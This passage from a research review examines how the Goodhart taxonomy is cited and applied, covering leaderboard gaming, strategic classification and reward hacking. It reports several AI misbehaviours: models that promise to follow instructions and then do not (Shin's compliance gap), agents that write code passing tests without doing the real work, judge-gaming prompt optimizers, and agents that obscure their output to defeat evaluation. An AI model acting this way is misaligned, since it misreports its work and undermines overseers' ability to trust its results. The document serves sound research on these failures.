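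Arena's objection about the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. These figures are inconsistent, since more variants should give a larger gain. Any such figure also depends on how much the simulated variants differ. Arena estimates the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and notes that it shrinks as new votes arrive. If all votes count equally, 3,000 new votes would halve it to 5.5 points, and 27,000 would reduce it to about 1 point.

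Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several private variants. But Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. This resembles Garrabrant's remedy of judging the winner by a second, independent measure. Counting only the new votes would completely remove the bias from picking the highest-scoring variant.

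A leaderboard can overstate how good its leader is even if nobody hides anything, because readers pick out the top score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) estimated this effect for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of the tasks, ranked all 173 models on it, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled down the average excess to estimate the excess for 500 tasks.

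The two leading models were tied at 79.2%, or 78.3% after the correction, and thirteen models were close enough to belong in the top tier. The highest score on the benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Keeping the tasks private would not reduce this inflation. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so reducing it to 0.3 points would take about 4,500 tasks.

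The inflation is smaller when variants resemble each other. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so their errors on a fixed benchmark are correlated. If that correlation were 0.75 in the earlier example, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 10 points instead of 20. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, account for this similarity when calculating how many hidden variants a published lead could survive.

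The method was applied to 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard where one provider's model ranked just above another's. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be evidence of a real advantage, even if there were no hidden variants. Hidden testing therefore matters for only a few of these comparisons, because ordinary noise could explain the lead in the rest.

Regressional Goodhart accurately describes this whole problem, but the researchers studied it without using that category. Xu and colleagues call the problem the winner's curse and trace the idea to auction theory, genetics and clinical trials. Yang and Chen cite neither Goodhart nor the taxonomy.

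### Training towards the test

Companies can also raise a score by changing the model to suit the test. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in their models' training data from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The models improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that an AI model judges the responses on ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how much a company would gain with human voters.

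If a variant won through lucky votes, its score will drop when new people vote on it. A model trained to please Arena's voters will mostly keep its high score because the new voters have similar tastes, so finding out whether it has really improved requires a different kind of test.

Meta's Llama 4 entry also had this problem. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had submitted "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

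Both practices are adversarial Goodhart, since the company wants a high rank and knows that customers rely on the ranking. But the right remedy depends on the underlying mechanism. Private testing exploits regressional error, which new votes correct. Tuning a model to voters' tastes is causal Goodhart if it raises the score without making the model more useful, and new votes don't correct it. Yang and Chen make a similar distinction in statistical terms. Their method covers a company that picks from a fixed set of variants, but not one that builds new variants in response to its benchmark results.

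### Strategic classification

Researchers who study strategic classification ask how people will change their behaviour if they know how an algorithm will judge them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school selected pupils by the number of books their parents own, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

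"Strategic Classification" models decisions about people as a game with two players. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. Contestant, who represents the people being judged, then decides whether to change their features, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a rejected person will change their features to gain acceptance if the change costs less than 2. Jury aims to classify people correctly by their original features.

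Suppose the school wants exactly those pupils whose families already own at least 100 books, and each new book costs 0.05. A family will buy up to 39 books to get its child in, so a published threshold of 100 would admit children from families that started with as few as 61. The school can fix this by raising the threshold to 139. A family with 100 books can still reach it, but one with 99 would have to spend 2, the full value of admission, so it won't buy the books.

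The rule is now perfectly accurate, but a family that started with 100 books has to buy 39 useless ones to get its child a place the child already deserved. Later researchers criticized the approach for social costs like this one.

Hardt and colleagues wanted rules that work even when they are public because they considered secrecy unreliable. Details of a rule can leak, outsiders can often work it out from the decisions, and the law sometimes requires transparency. Their approach is a mathematical version of what Manheim calls "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how people will exploit a metric before introducing it. The approach requires a good estimate of what gaming costs. If books cost half as much as the school thinks, families that started with 61 books can get in again.

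This model came two years before Garrabrant's post. Hardt and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, and their game contains the main elements of adversarial Goodhart. They build on research going back to 2004 about spammers and other adversaries.

In their model, a person's true quality never changes, so every response to the rule is manipulation. But people sometimes respond to a test by getting better at what it measures. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes a hypothetical software company that prefers applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. The rule encourages real improvement if contributing makes people better engineers. But if good engineers simply tend to contribute more, applicants who contribute to get the job will raise the proxy U without raising their skill, V.

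Miller and colleagues define the improvement a rule produces as the average V after people respond minus the average V before. If the difference is positive, the rule incentivizes improvement. Otherwise, it incentivizes gaming.

They then prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that produce improvement must also be able to work out cause and effect. Suppose we know that contributions and skill are directly linked, but not which causes the other. We ask the designer for a rule that raises skill when applicants can change only their contributions. If the designer finds one, contributions must cause skill, and if no such rule exists, skill must cause contributions. By repeating this for every linked pair, we could find the direction of every link, which we generally can't do from observational data alone.

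The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise the average of its effect, which holds for a broad class of models. Experiments or prior knowledge can supply the causal information needed to design good incentives, so the proof doesn't rule them out.

Whether a metric encourages improvement depends on how much effort each response takes, as well as on what causes what. An exam score doesn't cause knowledge, but an exam can still encourage learning. If passing is worth 10 units of effort to a student, studying takes 6 and copying takes 4, the student will copy. If stricter supervision raises the effort of copying to 8, the student will study. The proxy and its causal relation to the goal are the same in both cases. Miller and colleagues prove a similar point with a rule that uses only a non-causal feature but still produces improvement, because the response that takes the least effort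 also changes a cause of the goal, V.

Miller and colleagues define gaming in a way that is close to causal Goodhart, but they cite neither the taxonomy nor Goodhart. They draw on causal inference, economics, and earlier legal scholarship on gaming and improvement. They also go further than the taxonomy by modelling people's costs, which lets them predict how people will pursue a high score.

*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that any method for encouraging improvement must make assumptions about causes. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) argues that rules based on causal features can also become more accurate, because people who improve enough are no longer borderline cases.

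*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) draws on both lines of research. It studies systems where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. It cites the taxonomy among earlier work on metric failures, and cites strategic classification for models of how people respond to a rule. Its measures separate gaming from behaviour that improves welfare, a distinction much like the one Miller and colleagues drew.

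## How citing papers use the taxonomy

In May 2026, David Manheim's author profile in CitEc, an index of economics research, listed seven citations of his 2018 paper with Garrabrant. The paper's page in IDEAS, an economics library that uses the same index, lists six citing works, including a report on financial regulation, an article about instruments in nuclear power plants and one of Manheim's own papers. None of the six is about reward hacking or reward models, so the true total must be much higher.

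Researchers were still citing the paper in November 2026, when *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) listed it as a reference. Two 2026 papers about coding agents, *The Verification Horizon* and *Building to the Test*, also list it, as do *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) and *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025). These reference lists alone don't show how the citing papers used it.

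### Twenty papers, graded

In a separate sample of 20 papers, classified by each paper's most substantial use of the taxonomy, 15 only cite it, three use a category as a label, and two use one for more than labelling. The papers came from keyword searches and the research discussed in earlier sections, so they are not a random sample. Such searches favour papers that discuss Goodhart's law at length, so the sample probably overstates how often researchers use the categories. It excludes Manheim and Garrabrant's own papers and forum posts, including those by Thomas and Kwa, whose proof took its independence assumption from the regressional category.

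Some papers cite the taxonomy without using it, typically in one sentence of a related-work review. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) mentions only that Manheim and Garrabrant described variants of the law, and *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) does much the same. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) names all four categories but applies none of them. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) cites the taxonomy for the general point that a proxy stops tracking its target under enough optimization, then proposes four failure modes of its own and ways to test for them.

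*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports failures in systems that automatically rewrite prompts to score higher with an AI judge. Some failures involved extracting labels from the environment, and others involved mimicking the judge's phrasing. The paper could have sorted these failures into the four categories, but it credits Manheim and Garrabrant only with using Goodhart's law to organize the subject of reward hacking.

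Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, also cite the 2018 paper for Goodhart's law in general. They argue that regulations resemble reward functions because both set measurable thresholds without fully stating the intention behind them. They built 72 simulated settings, including 32 based on real regulations whose loopholes have since been closed. They removed the fixes and trained a language model to score well under the old rules, adding a new fix each time it found a loophole.

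Liu and colleagues could have cited Strathern's sentence instead of the taxonomy without affecting their results. Their model rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes without being told to look for them, compared with 54% for best-of-n sampling with the same number of attempts. The model may have read about some of these loopholes, which are public knowledge, but Liu and colleagues also used 40 invented settings.

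Liu and colleagues based their invented loopholes on patterns from older research, including Goodhart's. They might have improved the experiment by planting loopholes of each Goodhart type instead, to see which type the model found first.

### A label that does not fit

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) names a specific category from the taxonomy. It studies instructions that specify a method. For example, an assistant told to open fifty files one at a time agrees, then processes them all in one batch. The compliance gap is how often a model says it will follow the method minus how often it does. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions and complied in none, so its gap was 100 percentage points. Under default conditions, the six models tested complied in none of 60 sessions.

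Shin's first theorem is that training which rewards a model's text without observing its behaviour must produce a gap between what the model says and what it does. Shin calls this regressional Goodhart, meaning that the correlation between saying and doing breaks down at the optimum.

In the 2018 sense, regressional error is noise, so selecting for promises would still favour models that keep them, just less than the promises suggest. Shin's results don't look like noise. Models followed instructions to keep an audit trail, which Shin says training rewards, 97% of the time, but followed instructions to mask private data only 4% of the time. The closest original category is causal, because a model can learn to produce the promise (U) without doing what was promised (V).

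The choice of category affects the remedy. The usual remedy for regressional error is a more accurate proxy, which here might mean grading the text more carefully. Shin's second theorem implies that better grading can't recover information about the model's behaviour that the text doesn't contain. Nine people who read only the text identified none of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied. Shin therefore recommends checking the log of the tools the model used. This is good advice, but it doesn't follow from classifying the error as regressional, which would instead be a reason to improve the grading.

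Two other papers in the sample use the categories as labels. Belenky and colleagues assigned categories to types of exploit but built their detector without them. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) are more careful in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. They call the categories "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" and ask for evidence of the mechanism, because a symptom alone doesn't identify the mechanism.

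In Shin's case, a researcher could get such evidence by taking the most convincing promises from a model not yet trained on the reward and checking how often the model kept them. If convincing promises were a good sign of compliance before training but not after, that would point to the causal category.

### Categories put to work

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) applies the taxonomy more clearly than any other paper in the sample. It examines how errors in a reward model affect the language model trained on it, and uses the regressional model with normally distributed V and noise as a starting point to predict these effects.

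Under these assumptions, the correlation ρ between U and V determines both how well the proxy ranks answers and how useful it is for selection. The proxy ranks a random pair of answers correctly with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

and best-of-n sampling with it achieves a fraction ρ of the gain that sampling with V itself would achieve. If ρ is 0.6, the proxy ranks about 70% of pairs correctly and achieves 60% of the possible gain. If ρ is 0.8, both figures are about 80%.

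The paper then compares this model with experiments in which one reward model stands in for V and others serve as proxies. With one choice of V, V hardly fell as KL divergence increased, and the paper concludes that regressional Goodhart dominated. With another, V fell for nearly every proxy, and the paper infers that other Goodhart effects were involved. Both inferences depend on the regressional model. The second is sound if the noise is normal. The first is weaker, because Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart. They also drew a conclusion from a fall in V, so their paper counts as a working use too.

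The same model helps explain a result in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), which cites the taxonomy but isn't in the sample. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts tend to get worse answers from every model, and recognizing those prompts raises the overall correlation without helping anyone choose between answers to the same prompt.

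Picking the answer with the highest score achieved 21% of the possible gain. The regressional model predicts 27% from the correlation within prompts, which is fairly close, but 47% from the overall correlation. In a separate test on pairs, asking the judge to compare two answers directly instead of scoring each one raised the gain from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs were deliberately easy, but the improvement is what one would expect from a less noisy proxy.

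The full list of grades is:

| Grade | 2020–2024 | 2025–2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare citation | El-Mhamdi and Hoang; *Extinction Risks from AI*; Karwowski and colleagues; Laidlaw and colleagues; Rafailov and colleagues; Skalse and colleagues; *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*; Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*; *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*; *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*; Liu, Mou and colleagues; Majka and El-Mhamdi; *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*; *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* | 15 |
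| Label | None | Belenky and colleagues; Shin; Ulurmak and Kurban | 3 |
| Working use | Gao and colleagues; *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | None | 2 |

The two papers that apply the taxonomy both date from before 2025, but two are too few to show a trend. Researchers cite a lot of work in passing, so the high share of passing citations doesn't show that this taxonomy is less useful than others.

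### Changes in the definitions

Even authors who use the categories' names don't always mean the same thing by them. The table paraphrases the definitions in the original paper and five later papers.

| Source | Regressional | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manheim and Garrabrant | Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise | An action by the regulator breaks the relationship | An agent with different goals breaks the relationship |
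| *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* | The difference between U and V matters | U and V are not causally related, so changing one may not change the other | Adversaries try to game U |
| Gao and colleagues | U is V plus independent noise | A feature correlates with V through a common cause, but selecting on it doesn't raise V | The trained model actively manipulates U |
| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | U is V plus independent noise | – | – |
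| Shin | The correlation breaks at the optimum | – | – |
| Belenky and colleagues | The correlation weakens under optimization | U and V share a cause, but optimizing U doesn't change it | An optimizer exploits the gap between U and V |

The meaning of "regressional" has changed the most. Belenky and colleagues illustrate it with an agent asked to write fast code. With normal effort, fast code tends to be well engineered, but under hard optimization the agent writes code that is fast and impossible to maintain. This is extremal Goodhart in the original sense, because speed and good engineering go together only in the ordinary range. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation (estimating within the range of the data) and extrapolation (estimating beyond it). The definitions of "regressional" given by Shin and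 by Belenky and colleagues both describe a failure of extrapolation.

The 2018 paper contributes to this misreading. It defines every Goodhart effect as a collapse of the relationship between U and V, gives "Tails come apart" as another name for the regressional kind, and adds that an inexact metric diverges from the goal in the tail. A reader could easily conclude that regressional Goodhart means a correlation that holds for moderate scores and fails for high ones.

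What Gao and colleagues call causal Goodhart is close to a case that the 2018 paper excludes from that category. In the 2018 paper, causal Goodhart always involves an action by the regulator, who need not be mistaken about anything. For example, a regulator might use a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind. In the excluded case, a regulator overlooks a shared cause of U and V but only selects on U. The paper states that this can produce regressional or extremal Goodhart but not causal Goodhart.

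Belenky and colleagues' definition also includes a shared cause, but optimization doesn't change it. In the 2018 paper's version, the regulator changes the shared cause. Suppose students' scores on two tests are correlated, partly because some students are better at taking tests. A teacher who trains everyone in test-taking may raise both scores, but the scores will probably be less correlated because students will differ less in that skill.

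The definitions of adversarial Goodhart all involve something that exploits the proxy, but they differ on whether the exploiter needs a goal of its own. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* summarizes the taxonomy as a division between benign drift and optimization that seeks the gap between the proxy and the intended goal. It treats this gap as a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends. In the 2018 paper, the agent's goals matter, because the same metric can work with a cooperative agent and fail with one whose goals conflict with the regulator's.

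### Similar failures under different names

Citing papers sometimes put similar failures in different categories. Shin classifies a model that promises to read fifty files and doesn't as regressional. Belenky and colleagues classify an agent that writes a program to pass a test without doing the real work as extremal. In both cases, the system produces evidence of work it hasn't done, and both failures are probably causal under the 2018 definitions. Krakovna and Kumar might call Shin's case extremal, because the reward doesn't account for what the model does, much as the reward in their robot example didn't account for a vase.

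*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses a different pair of names. In its "Goodhart regime", the evaluation is fixed, and the agent shifts effort from qualities that aren't evaluated to those that are. In its "Campbell regime", the agent also makes its output harder to evaluate. For example, if a grader checks reports for accuracy but not for clarity, an agent in the Goodhart regime neglects clarity, while one in the Campbell regime writes so obscurely that the grader can no longer check accuracy.

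The second name refers to Campbell's law: the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more people corrupt it. Manheim and Garrabrant had used this name for a kind of adversarial Goodhart, but in their model the agent exploits the regulator's selection without making the metric harder to apply. "Campbell" therefore refers to two different behaviours, and "Goodhart" can mean all four mechanisms or only one of these two regimes.

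The division into regimes has a practical purpose. Evaluating more qualities improves the outcome in the Goodhart regime because the agent can't weaken the evaluation. The outcome in the Campbell regime is still conjecture.

### Whether loose names still help

Even when used loosely, the category names can help people find related work. A student who searches for "regressional Goodhart" could find Gao and colleagues' measurements, the proofs about heavy tails and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. Research on the same problem under another name, such as the winner's curse, is harder to connect with these. Readers can also judge a mislabelled result for themselves.

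But "Goodhart's law" and "reward hacking" already serve this purpose, and most of the papers in the sample manage with those terms. The category names are worth adding only if they divide the research consistently. Inconsistent names can mislead. For example, someone who took Shin's label literally might look up the proofs about regressional Goodhart and conclude that training can't make compliance worse, although those proofs don't apply to a reward that ignores behaviour.

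Gao et al. and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* avoid this problem for the regressional category by writing it as a formula, so a reader can check whether the noise is independent, whatever the category is called. Authors could instead say in words whether the error depends on V and whether selection alone produces the failure, which is usually enough to tell regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart apart.
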